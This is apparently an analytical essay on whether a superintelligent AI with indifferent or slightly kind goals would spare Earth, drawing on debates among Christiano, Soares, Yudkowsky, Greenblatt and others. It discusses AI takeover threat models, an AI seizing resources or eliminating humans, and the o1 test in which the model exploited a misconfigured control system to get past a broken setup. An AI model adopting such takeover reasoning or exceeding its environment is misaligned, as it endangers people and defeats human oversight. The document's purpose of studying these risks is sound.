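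This is a good reason not to assume that every superintelligence would want the whole Solar System, but a weaker reason to expect an indifferent one to spare Earth. An AI with random desires about every feature of the world would probably have desires about Earth too, so it wouldn't be indifferent. Some of these AIs would dislike digging up the planet, but others would want to turn it into something people couldn't live on. If an AI had no desires about Earth, its main reasons not to dig up the planet would be the energy, machinery, time and risk involved, which people can at least estimate.

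Tarsney tries to keep what is true in the general thesis without dividing the world into regions. He ranks situations by the range of outcomes an agent could bring about in them, and with what probabilities. If one situation extends that range in every direction, an expected-utility maximizer with random goals is almost certain to choose it. He suggests that more money, energy or computing power might extend the range in this way, but admits that this requires quite a bit of idealization, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

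He proves that no general ranking by power can settle all of those choices. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can choose one of two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that likes three of the four outcomes would choose the first, because it would then be certain of an outcome it liked, instead of having a five-in-six chance. An agent that likes only one outcome would choose the second, which gives it a one-in-two chance instead of one in three.

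An AI whose goals were easy to satisfy might care more about preventing a few disasters than about acquiring more resources. That could lead it to leave most of them alone, or to get rid of anyone who might cause a disaster.

If an AI is indifferent to Earth, always takes the better option, still has a use for more resources, and can get more resources from the planet than it uses to extract them, then it will use the planet. The size of space doesn't weaken any step in that argument. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the conditions. Apart from indifference, the condition most likely to fail is that the AI still has a use for more resources.

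### Could an AI have enough?

In the Bit Universe, an AI that had already turned every bit in space into a 1 would gain nothing by burning Earth. Theorem 2 would not apply, because extra resources would no longer improve the AI's score. An AI whose goal can be fully met would be in the same position once it had met that goal.

Noah Smith thinks a superintelligence could make itself stop wanting more resources. Economists usually assume that consumers can always find some small change that would leave them better off, so they always want more. In a passage that Marginal Revolution reprinted, Smith argues that this would not hold for an AI able to rewrite its own wants. It could give itself a "bliss point", a state it had no wish to improve on, and then it would have no use for unlimited land, water or energy. He thinks people are already moving in this direction, since consumption of goods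 levels off as societies get richer and spend more on services. He also proposes letting fairly smart AIs change their own goals as a safety technique, so that each could become a "harmless stoner".

Consumption in rich countries has levelled off, which is weak evidence that an AI with no concern for humans would leave some resources unused. But consumption there is still high, with the average American using about 10 kilowatts of power from all sources, roughly a hundred times what a human body runs on. Worldwide, the amount of material extracted each year has more than tripled since 1970.

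It is also unclear why an AI would want to change its own goal. An AI that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would judge the change by the goal it had at the time. If it made itself content with a thousand digits, it would calculate fewer, so it would not make the change. Gallow is sceptical about most of instrumental convergence, but finds that agents with random desires lean towards keeping the ones they have.

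Smith's idea works better for an AI that wants to feel satisfied, or to see a high number on an internal counter, than for one that wants something in the outside world. The first kind could set its counter to the maximum and stop working. But it might then want to protect the counter for as long as possible, and a very cautious AI could use a great many resources for that.

### Diminishing returns

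An AI with no bliss point might still value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) suggests that advanced societies might therefore have no incentive to colonize whole galaxies, which could explain why humans have seen no sign of aliens.

Diminishing returns would protect Earth less than they may seem to, because they reduce the value of what the AI spends as well as what it gains. Suppose an AI owns a million units of energy, and using Earth would consume one unit and yield ten. If the AI values every unit equally, it gains nine units' worth of value. If value rises with the natural logarithm of what it owns, it gains only about 0.000009. But the unit it spends loses value in the same proportion as the ten it receives, so using Earth still leaves the AI better off.

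The result could change if taking more resources had a downside that didn't shrink as the AI gained resources, such as effort it disliked. An AI with vast resources and a fixed dislike of effort might pass up even a large gain. This dislike could also keep it from settling distant galaxies, as Vallstrom suggests. Slight concern for humans could work the same way. But an AI that was indifferent to humans and didn't mind effort would leave resources unused only if it reached a point at which more were worth exactly nothing to it.

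### One unfilled goal, or a lasting doubt

The main reply to hopes like Smith's is that an agent rarely has only goals that can be fully satisfied. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares people's wish for oxygen with their wish to improve the world. A diver with a broken air supply will fight to reach the surface, but nobody on land hoards oxygen. People on land are free to pursue other wishes, some of which have no obvious end, and someone with even one insatiable wish will always want something.

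Even a very weak insatiable goal would be enough to give an AI a use for everything it could reach. An AI might care almost entirely about a project that one nuclear power station can run, and a millionth as much about calculating more digits of pi. Once it had the power station, more resources could not help its main project, so every further choice about resources would depend on pi. It would treat the Solar System much as an AI that cared only about calculating pi would.

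This argument is sound if an AI adds up its goals and at least one has no upper limit. According to the website, this is likely because training gives AIs many messy goals, so at least one will probably be hard to satisfy. That is plausible, but it is a guess about how goals develop. Even many goals could all have limits if the same training produced them. Adding up goals could also help humans, because if one of the AI's weak leftover goals were concern for people, it would compete only with the other leftover goals.

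An AI might also never be sure it had succeeded. The website gives the example of an AI that wants only to paint one particular car red. It could keep checking the colour, then build defences in case anyone tried to paint it blue. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure the car is red, and another check would cut its remaining doubt by 90%. If it tries to make that probability as high as possible, it will make the check and then look for another. Checking the car would take very little sunlight, but the AI could use almost any amount to guard it against every possible threat until the end of time.

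But this turns the satiable goal into an insatiable one, which is to be as certain as possible. An AI that wanted the car to be red with at least 99% probability would already have finished. Such an agent, called a satisficer, accepts any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that Herbert Simon suggested satisficers in 1956.

Yudkowsky replies that a satisficer might not stay one. *Can we just make it lazy?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, describes a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working mind to do all their work. A lazy AI could do the same, because a plan to build a maximizer would also be good enough.

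The story shows that a satisficer could build a maximizer, but not that it would. The satisficer could also do the job itself and then stop, which would be good enough. That seems much easier than designing a new mind if the job is painting a car, but designing the new mind might be easier if the job is curing cancer.

The argument is stronger over long periods, because the change might need to happen only once. If a satisficer had a 0.1% chance each year of building a maximizer or turning into one, and maximizers never turned back, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years. To keep the long-term risk low, someone would have to make the yearly chance extremely small or keep reducing it.

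*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a longer page on the same website, predicts that developers couldn't train this kind of restraint into a superintelligence. It argues that "push on reality" in some direction is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than pushing a little and making sure nothing else pushes harder, and it calls this a recurring lesson of research so far. The claim may be right, but it can't settle the argument with someone like Smith, who expects a sufficiently capable mind to be able to make itself content.

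### Would developers keep building more ambitious AIs?

Yudkowsky also makes an argument that doesn't depend on how minds work inside. He writes that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Customers want AIs that finish difficult work, and *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, also on the book's website, argues that harder tasks, such as developing medical cures, need more initiative. So companies will train AIs to take initiative.

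The more superintelligences are built, the more likely it is that at least one will be ambitious. If nine in ten would be easygoing, and companies built twenty with independently chosen goals, there would be an 88% chance of at least one ambitious superintelligence. The chance would be lower if similar training gave the AIs similar goals, or if an early, easygoing superintelligence stopped people from building the others.

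Yudkowsky's example of an ambitious AI is OpenAI's o1. In 2024, OpenAI tested whether o1 could break into another computer and find a hidden piece of text, but that computer had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the computer with a command that printed the text.

This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence. It is much weaker evidence of endless appetite, because the task was over once the model had the text. A company can profit from an AI that works all night on a tax return, but doesn't need one that keeps improving the return after filing it. An AI that covered the Sun with collectors would be a worse failure for OpenAI than one that hid in the woods. The commercial argument shows that companies will avoid building lazy AIs. To show that they will end up with insatiable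 ones, it also needs the premise that companies can't reliably produce persistence without endless appetite, which Yudkowsky's opponents dispute.

### Contented, but only after using Earth

An AI could have a goal with a firm limit and still ruin Earth before reaching it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a goal can be possible to satisfy without being easy to satisfy. An AI that would be content with a few solar systems would still start on Earth, and using up Earth's resources first might be the most direct way to get them.

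The limit would have to be very low to protect people by itself. An AI content with one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need only 1/20,000 of the power humanity uses. It could share the planet without anyone noticing its heat. Even 10¹⁶ watts is very little compared with the Sun's output, but an AI that generated that much power from fusion on the ground would give off enough heat to warm Earth by 6 kelvins.

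The second AI could put its power stations in space instead. If it didn't mind waiting, and would achieve its goal just as fully in the end, it would lose nothing it valued. An AI indifferent to humans would then have no reason to prefer either plan, and might pick whichever it thought of first. Earth would be easiest to save in this situation, because even the slightest preference for leaving people alone would lead the AI to choose space.

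## How much concern for humans would be enough

In most cases an AI would lose something by sparing Earth, so its preference for leaving people alone would have to outweigh that loss. Even if an AI cared very little about people, the size of the sacrifice it would make for them would depend on the form of its preferences as well as on how much it cared. Two AIs that would make the same sacrifice for Earth today could treat it quite differently once they had more resources.

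### One small concern, measured in stars

Suppose an AI expects never to leave the Solar System and, to spare Earth, would give up at most a millionth of what it has. Then it discovers that it can reach other galaxies. Ord's lower estimate is that 10²¹ stars are within reach, so if sparing Earth means losing a billionth of everything, mostly through delay, the AI would lose about a trillion stars, or 17 galaxies.

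Suppose value simply adds up, so that each star is worth as much to the AI as the last:

value = stars used for its other goals + 0.000001 if Earth is spared

The second term stays the same however many stars there are. The AI would still give up only a millionth of one star to leave Earth alone, but doing so would now mean losing a trillion, so its concern is too weak by a factor of 10¹⁸. This is the situation in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Theorem 3, where an agent that cares a little about a region takes from it anyway. Even if the AI gave itself only a one-in-a-million chance of settling the reachable universe, its expected loss would still be a million stars.

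For an AI like this, the size of space makes Earth less safe. If sparing Earth always meant giving up a billionth of everything the AI could reach, it would spare Earth when it expected to settle fewer than 1,000 stars, but not when it expected to settle more.

Now suppose returns diminish, and value rises with the natural logarithm of the AI's resources:

value = ln(stars used for its other goals) + 0.000001 if Earth is spared

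If an AI values the logarithm of the number of stars it has, losing a billionth of them to spare Earth lowers that value by about 0.000000001, whether it has one star or 10²¹. If its concern for humans makes sparing Earth worth 0.000001 on the same scale, the gain is a thousand times the loss, so it spares Earth. It would do otherwise only if its concern fell below a billionth.

If the AI can also choose how much to spend on humans, logarithms give a simple rule. Let w be the weight it puts on humans and s the share of resources it spends on them:

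value = (1 − w) × ln(1 − s) + w × ln(s)

At the best split, moving a little more to humans gains as much as it loses elsewhere, so w/s = (1 − w)/(1 − s), which gives s = w. An AI that gives humans a weight of a millionth therefore devotes a millionth of its resources to them. This result depends on the logarithm of zero being minus infinity, which makes giving humans nothing infinitely bad. In a milder version, the AI might count something it already has, such as recordings of human life, as equal to devoting a share k to humans. It would then devote only about w − k to them, and nothing if k were larger than w.

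Diminishing returns also have to be steep. Suppose an AI could reach 10²¹ stars and value rose with the square root of resources, so that four times as many stars were worth twice as much. An AI that would have given up a millionth of the Solar System for Earth would now give up about 32,000 stars, which is still 30 million times too few. It would give up enough only if value rose about as slowly as the seventh root of resources, so that doubling its resources made things only about 10% better by its own standards.

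A third possibility is that the AI has many sub-goals and divides the stars among them in proportion to their weights, through something like the bargaining between parties in a coalition government. A sub-goal of protecting humans with a millionth of the weight would get 10¹⁵ stars. Transferring 0.1% of those to the other sub-goals would make up for the delay, even if each of the others counts twice as many stars as twice as good.

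| How the AI values resources | Most it would give up for Earth | Does it pay a trillion stars? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds them up | A millionth of one star | No |
| Square root | About 32,000 stars | No |
| Logarithm | 10¹⁵ stars | Yes |
| Budgets for sub-goals | 10¹⁵ stars | Yes |

The bargaining result depends on the rules of the coalition. If the sub-goals settled each question by majority vote and couldn't trade votes, one with a millionth of the votes would almost never get its way. The number of sub-goals matters too. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that an AI might care about a nearly endless list of things as much as it cares about humans. If there were ten billion such things with equal weights, each would get a ten-billionth of the resources, a tenth of the share needed to spare Earth here.

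### Peaches and apples

Greenblatt estimated a roughly 20% chance that a small motive to keep humans alive would not be enough. A commenter on his post thought he had this backwards, arguing that small motives do nothing by default and that an AI would need some extra mechanism to make them matter. Even a billionth of the reachable universe is at least one galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars.

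The commenter explained this with fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 just eats peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time or setting aside 1% of the pantry for them. Even if they liked variety, they might rotate among their five favourite fruits and never buy an apple if apples were only their tenth favourite.

Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming diminishing returns or a love of variety. By slight caring he meant being willing to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources on humans, and he would call the taste for apples a "slight preference". An AI that cared slightly would make small sacrifices for humans at the margin in the decisions it faced. It would keep spending that share after learning that it was extremely rich, whereas an AI with a slight preference would first check how big the universe was.

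He conceded that an AI that cared only about how matter ended up arranged would have no reason to favour humans just because they were using some of it first. But people often care about other things as well. He thought even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total good they do, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

Greenblatt and the commenter agree about the arithmetic. Greenblatt's definition of slight caring includes the willingness to give up resources, so such caring would be enough almost by definition. They disagree about whether a trained AI would care in that way. The commenter accepted that people sometimes do, and that a "parliament" of sub-agents might, but thought it a bad description of AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

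Another participant called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share humans' insensitivity to scale, because a mind that ignored scale would be bad at many other things. This seems too strong. An AI has to count galaxies correctly to plan a trip to them, but it needn't value them in proportion to their number. According to Wiblin, more than 10,000 people have pledged to give 10% of their income to charity through the organisation Giving What We Can. Someone can keep that pledge, and so give ten times as much after a tenfold pay rise, without being any worse at arithmetic.

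People don't seem to add up value linearly when they think about the distant future, either. Matthew Barnett, who posts as MatthewJBar, cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Someone who added up all the future lives it would prevent would judge extinction far worse than a disaster that left survivors. But this is evidence about humans, and an AI could learn to predict such answers without sharing the attitude behind them.

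The linear view leads to strange results when applied to people. One commenter estimated that a kilogram of matter could do at least 10³⁵ computing operations a second, and that keeping a person in minimal comfort would take about 100 times their body weight in matter. One second of one human life would then use up about 10³⁹ operations, or roughly three billion years of work by all the computers that now exist. The commenter concluded that an AI that had taken over would not keep humans in biological form. Someone else replied that if they accepted this argument, their own values would also have to favor a universe without biological humans. Most people would reject that conclusion, so either they don't value computing in this way or they value people for a reason the calculation leaves out.

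### Training AIs to prefer a sure thing

If the form of an AI's preferences matters this much, developers could try to shape it. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, meaning that they would rather have a modest amount for certain than gamble on a much larger one.

MacAskill considers a period when an AI might have a 50% chance of taking over the world. An AI that values money linearly is indifferent between a certain $1 million and a 50% chance of $2 million. If the whole world economy is worth about a quadrillion dollars, people would have to offer such an AI $500 trillion to make peace as attractive as a 50% chance of seizing everything.

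A logarithmic AI would settle for much less. If it expected to be left with $1,000 after a failed takeover, it would value $1 billion as highly as the gamble, because $1 billion is the square root of the product of $1,000 and $1 quadrillion. That is 500,000 times less than the linear AI would want. Humans are mostly like the logarithmic AI. Wiblin says in the interview that it would be crazy for a person to value resources linearly, since each extra dollar is less useful than the one before.

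In expected utility theory, the curve relating utility to resources determines both risk aversion and diminishing returns. So training an AI to be risk-averse, if it worked, might also help humans after a takeover, by leading an AI that cared slightly about them to give them a share of its resources instead of a fixed amount.

That hope could fail if an AI learned to turn down gambles simply because its trainers rewarded it for doing so, and still valued the last galaxy as much as the first when nothing was uncertain. To detect this, a developer would also have to give the AI choices without risk, for instance by asking it to divide a guaranteed sum of money between two causes, then a sum a thousand times larger. An AI that valued each dollar for its favourite cause equally would put almost everything there both times.

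The other gap is that the stakes in training would be much smaller than those in the decision about Earth. Suppose developers test an AI with sums of up to a trillion dollars and find that its preferences are logarithmic throughout that range. The choice about Earth could involve 10²¹ stars, and the tests would not show whether its preferences stay logarithmic at that scale.

### Rules that don't weigh outcomes

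The AI described so far compares what it would gain with what it would lose. If an AI instead ruled out killing people from the start, neither the weight it put on humans nor the number of galaxies at stake would affect its decision. A chess program similarly considers only legal moves, so it never works out what it would gain by moving a rook diagonally.

Vladimir Nesov thinks AIs could easily acquire a motive of this kind. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he suggests that AIs with messy values, loosely inspired by human culture, would tend to respect the boundaries of any being whose interests matter morally, whether human or octopus person. Such an AI would respect the boundaries of existing humans but have no urge to create humans if there were none, because its motive isn't a fondness for them.

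Nesov develops the idea in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, where he writes that a superintelligence could aim at non-coercion. Things that existed when it started would then keep some autonomy because they were already there, even if the superintelligence could replace them with something better. This answers the fruit argument, because humans would not have to be the best use of a galaxy or anything else, just as a homeowner does not have to show that their house is the best use of the land.

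Nesov used to find such motives implausible because he imagined a superintelligence that began with a formal goal and pursued it to the limit. He now expects messier AIs to come first and to build the powerful optimizers. If these early AIs succeeded in giving the optimizers their own values, they wouldn't let the optimizers violate the spirit of those values, even where that seemed to mean giving up something valuable. But Nesov accepts that if the early AIs don't mind wiping out humanity, their successors won't either. The early AIs might also fail to pass on their values, just as humans might fail to pass on theirs to the early AIs.

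Joe Carlsmith describes a related motive in *Being nicer than Clippy*, whose title refers to an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. On his account, an agent with nice values responds directly to what other agents want. If aliens don't want to be killed, that alone is a reason not to kill them. But it is one reason among others rather than a strict rule, so an AI that was nice in this sense might still weigh it against 17 galaxies.

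Strict rules can fail too. An AI that obeyed a rule against attacking people could still boil the oceans or let its solar collectors block the sunlight, since neither is an attack. Researchers have tried to make the idea of a boundary more exact. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes a 2022 proposal by the researcher known as Davidad, who hopes to find a set of measurable features of the world such that keeping them all near zero would make humanity very probably safe. Davidad bases much of this hope on Critch and Garrabrant's work to define boundaries formally. The features would have to cover the heat and light that reach Earth as well as anything that touches a human body.

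A strict rule would also have to allow some risk. Almost any large project has some chance of killing someone, so a rule that allowed no chance would stop an AI from taking on nearly all of them. If developers set the limit at one in a million for each action, an AI that took ten million actions at that limit would, on average, kill someone about ten times.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that people's respect for boundaries has limits. The commenter imagined a planet of conscious beings whose ordinary morality holds that the best future is to build a machine that turns everyone into paperclips, including their children, who could grow up to want something else if someone else raised them. The commenter predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention. An AI might similarly respect human boundaries in general but interfere if people did something it found equally appalling,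 such as factory farming.

The outcome also depends on whose boundaries the AI respects. In a discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov conceded that a very stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. That might satisfy an AI that wanted humanity to have a future, but it would break a rule about leaving existing people alone.

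Another commenter there called the arrangement very fragile. If the AIs valued humans slightly less, humans would die out, and if they valued humans slightly more, humans would get a real share of power. This fits an AI that adds up value, which switches abruptly to sparing Earth once Earth is worth more to it than what it gives up by doing so. The range of workable weights is much wider if the AI values resources logarithmically or sets aside a budget for humans. It could then give humans any weight from a billionth to, say, a thousandth, which is a million times larger, and still spare Earth and keep at least 99.9% of everything.

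### Concerns too small to act on

In his post, Greenblatt raises the possibility that an AI with the right kind of concern for humans, and enough of it, might still never act on it. He writes that people and organisations almost never do a good job on priorities that are extremely small, need very few resources and are unrelated to the rest of what they do.

A person who gave a billionth of their waking life to some cause would spend less than two seconds on it, which isn't long enough to decide what to do. Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, so a billionth would be about $100,000 a year, far less than humanity would spend on meetings to agree how to use it.

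An AI could divide its attention more finely than a person can. If it ran the equivalent of a billion human minds, it could give Earth a billionth of its thinking by assigning one of them to Earth full time. Greenblatt likewise suspects that AIs carrying out a huge industrial expansion would be better able than humans to act on tiny priorities. He considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would knowingly have a slight preference for keeping humans alive and never get around to acting on it.

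But if only one mind in a billion cared about humans, it would need authority over the rest to protect them. The systems that ran the smelters and laid out the power stations would be trying to build quickly, and it would have to tell them to stop before the planet overheated. It would have to do this early, in the busiest years of the expansion, when a delay would set the work back the most.

The commenter who wrote about peaches gave another reason why a slight concern for humans might not lead to action. In the commenter's example, a language model plays a game in which it chooses what to replace each galaxy with, and one option is a preserved Earth. It usually picks the options it values most, but sometimes picks others. If preserving an Earth took a single choice, the model would occasionally do it. If it took a long plan, the model would have many chances to switch back to something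 it valued more. A model that chose Earth one time in a thousand, and had to choose it four times in a row, would succeed once in a trillion attempts. A model's quick answer about what it would pick may therefore reveal little about what it would carry through.

An AI that cared only a little about humans could still protect Earth by making a rule to leave it alone before telling its factories where to build. Governments protect wildlife in a similar way. Most spend only a small part of their budgets on it, and deciding whether to save each tree or cut it for timber would take too much work, so they mark out a reserve on a map. After that, a logging company's planners only have to check the map.

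## Whether an AI would have that much concern, and of the right kind

Wildlife reserves are also evidence that powerful beings can care a little about weaker ones. In a forum exchange with Soares, Christiano uses evidence of this kind to argue that AIs might care a little about people. He defines this kindness narrowly, as helping weak beings that already exist to get what they want, even though they have no power to insist on it. He measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend this way. He doesn't think humans would have to die if an AI's share were a billionth, but at a trillionth they might survive only as uploads.

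### One kind species

Christiano's argument has five steps:

1. Humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting what weaker beings want.
2. Humans are the only minds this capable that anyone has observed, so the one known case is kind.
3. Human preferences are messy and varied. If an AI's are too, it has many chances to end up with at least one kind preference.
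4. A kindness that uses a trillionth of an agent's resources hardly handicaps it, so neither evolution nor training would do much to remove it.
5. Nobody is therefore entitled to be nearly certain that AIs will have less than a trillionth.

He thought Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90% confident of that. If they were right, AIs would be at least a million times less kind than people. Soares answered that he hadn't really tried to put a number on it and wasn't sure he would go above 90%.

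A single kind species, such as humans, can be strong evidence that kind minds are common. Someone might start out thinking it a thousand times more likely that one mind in a million is kind than that half are. Meeting one kind species is 500,000 times more probable on the second view, so afterwards they should favour it by 500 to one. But this applies to AIs only if they come from the same pool of minds as humans. As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky thinks perhaps 5% of alien species would be kind, but practically no AIs would.

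The example would also count for less if people had chosen to ask about kindness because humans happen to have it. Christiano compares this to a Texan who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Someone who noticed that humans like art and concluded that AIs will too would be making that mistake. He thinks kindness is different, because any species that built a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI was about to kill them.

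The third step depends on how independent an AI's preferences are of one another. Suppose a mind has a thousand equally strong preferences, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind. If those chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one preference is kind. If training makes either all of them kind or none, the chance is 0.1%.

Random preferences could also include nasty ones. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, that an AI that picked up preferences from whatever it read, with no bias towards what people like, would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven. Christiano partly agrees. In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he writes that sparing people would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would matter more than those resources.

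### What humans spend on other species

Christiano's figure for humans can be checked against spending on conservation. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, and its partners estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conserving nature in 2019. That was about 0.15% of world output, or 1,500 millionths. Much of this money also buys things people want for themselves, such as clean water and tourism. Even if only a hundredth of it was spent for the sake of other species, that would be 15 millionths of world output.

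Nature has fared badly under humans. People have cleared about a third of the forest that grew after the last ice age. Between 1970 and 2020, the vertebrate populations tracked by the conservation group WWF shrank by an average of 73%. Wild mammals make up only about 5% of the total weight of all mammals, and humans and their livestock make up the rest.

These losses don't refute Christiano, because saving nature would cost much more than humans are spending. The Paulson Institute estimated that it would take $722 billion to $967 billion a year, around 1% of world output, and the world was spending roughly a sixth of that. Governments were spending two to four times as much on farming, forestry and fishing subsidies that harm wildlife as the world spent on protecting it. Sparing Earth, by contrast, might take a billionth of an AI's resources. If people could stop every extinction for a billionth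 of world output, about $100,000 a year, a single rich person would probably pay it.

The timing of protection is less encouraging. Hunters reduced North America's bison from tens of millions to fewer than a thousand by the late 1880s. Serious protection came only after that, and the continent now has several hundred thousand, but the recovery did nothing for the animals that died. Similarly, if an AI became concerned about people only after its busiest years of building, there might be very few of them left.

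### Cows and horses

Conservation mostly protects species, whereas the kindness Christiano describes is about what individual creatures want. He says, for example, that people care a little about actual cows getting what they want, and kill them only because it meaningfully helps with some other goal. In his view, they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

People seem to be least generous to the animals they have the most use for. They kill about 300 million cattle a year, and more than 80 billion land animals altogether. Charities for farmed animals spend perhaps $200 million to $300 million a year, or two to three millionths of world output. Welfare laws and higher egg prices add to that, so the total still exceeds Christiano's millionth, but by much less than the conservation figures suggest.

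In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that there are still cows because humans don't yet know how to take a cow apart and rebuild the parts into something more useful to them. He thinks the number of cows might drop sharply once laboratories can grow good meat. Horses have already gone through a similar decline. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors took over their work.

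There are now more than 6 million horses in the country, mainly because people like them. Soares agrees that an AI that liked having humans around would keep some. But it would have to like humans more than anything else it could make from the same atoms. He also thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

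### Was human kindness an accident?

Yudkowsky traces human kindness to a series of historical accidents that an AI would not share. Early humans needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to track debts and kinship exactly, so they relied on rougher feelings of goodwill. They lived mostly among allies and understood other people by imagining themselves in the same position. Later, religions and a belief in moral truth happened to spread.

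Christiano counts about ten such accidents and draws the opposite conclusion. If kindness needed all ten, and each had an even chance of happening, only about one species in a thousand would be kind. But each seems like it would add some kindness on its own. With the same even chances, about 95% of species would have at least three of the ten, and other species would have sources of kindness that humans lack.

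He can also list things that might make AIs kind. Developers train them in settings where kindness to people is rewarded, and on the writing of people who are often kind. Users constantly expect them to seem kind. Humans, by contrast, evolved without anyone trying to make them kind.

According to Christiano, Yudkowsky expects this sort of training to produce "ice cream and condoms" rather than kindness. People evolved a taste for sugar and fat because foods containing them kept their ancestors alive, and they now love ice cream, which those ancestors never ate. They evolved a desire for sex because it led to children, and they invented condoms. Likewise, an AI rewarded for pleasing people might come to want something that accompanied their approval in training, and later find a way to get it without people.

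Human kindness also departs from its original purpose, though. It may have begun as help for relatives and allies, but it now extends to strangers, whales and characters in novels. So AIs whose motives diverge from the purpose they were trained for could end up less kind than their developers intended, or kind to more beings. Christiano thinks considerations like Yudkowsky's could lower the chance of a slightly kind AI to 50% or somewhat less, but nowhere near zero.

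### Caring in the wrong way

Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But his main objection is that there are many ways to care about weak beings, and few of them would be good for those beings.

In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky suppose that an AI does spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant any wish within an energy budget, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. If one person in a million would wish for that, 8,000 people would. To prevent this, the AI might keep people apart and let each of them ruin their own mind with careless wishes. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might keep people only as uploads, without supervising them, and the first one to master the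 system could become a permanent dictator.

Or it might decide that all animals matter nearly as much as people, and devote most of its help to nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber humans by about 60 billion to one in the soil alone. If the AI spent a millionth of its resources on animals and gave each one an equal share, all humans together would get less than 10⁻¹⁶ of its resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. They also describe an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty. Such an AI would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't think this one is plausible, since engineers good enough to get everything else right would surely have noticed the omission. An AI with 95% of human values wouldn't necessarily produce a future 95% as good.

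Christiano finds this a misleading picture of how caring works. Most people who tried to help another species, and saw that it hated their help, would try something else. He imagines a weak species discussing what humans will do when they arrive. One member hopes the humans will leave the species alone with a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure that the humans will have strong opinions about how other species should live, and will transform theirs in a way as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the second member is being unreasonable about humans, except possibly some utilitarians, so he doesn't see why we should be nearly certain that AIs would act this way.

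Soares replied that the creatures might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start. Plenty of teenagers have terrible philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they could. Other beings, such as babies, can't be asked, and it is unclear whether an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. Soares believes that satisfying preferences well means working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and he doubts that most AIs would care about that.

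Christiano answered that nobody has to go that far to avoid killing everyone. He seems right, because nearly all humans would say they don't want to die, and an AI that consulted them at all would learn this first. It is much harder to work out what humans should become over the next 10,000 years, and on that question Soares's worry is serious.

Several of the bad outcomes on the website would leave people alive on a habitable planet. An AI that enforced the morals of the 2020s, for instance, might have good reason to protect the air and the oceans. So the argument is stronger against the hope of a good future than against the hope that an AI would spare Earth. Soares said the exchange had made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI with unintended goals would keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them.

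### Better than the original

An AI might also care about people but prefer an improved version of them. Soares said he might pay $5 for all the fish in the world to get what they want, but not if the same $5 could change the fish so that they understood friendship, and then give them what they wanted. This is like the choice between peaches and apples, except that both options are ways of being kind. A bigger budget for kindness wouldn't help the original fish if all of it went to the improved ones.

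Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even people who love nature would, if they had the technology, do something about the insect larvae that eat other animals alive, perhaps by giving the victims an anaesthetic or getting rid of the larvae. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably also want to change some things about it.

An AI's edits to humans could be drastic. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, another page on the book's website, includes a parable by Soares in which an AI burns everyone on Earth for fuel and then fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that nobody watches. The dancing puppets are vaguely human, with certain features exaggerated to satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suggested that a language model's ideal human might be a mind much better than any person at producing internet text.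 He called this very speculative.

Humans have done something similar to wolves. There are more than 700 million dogs and perhaps 250,000 wolves, and many of the dogs have faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. But people never wiped out wolves completely, and several countries now spend money on bringing them back. People who are rich enough can keep both the dogs they bred and the wolves, as long as the wolves don't take up much room.

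Habryka's deeper objection is that the idea of kindness to existing beings might not make sense on careful reflection. He compares Christiano to someone from an earlier age who is shocked that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky. People today do nothing for the gods because they stopped believing the gods exist, not because they became less kind. A superintelligence might likewise conclude that "what this human wants" was never a clear enough idea to act on.

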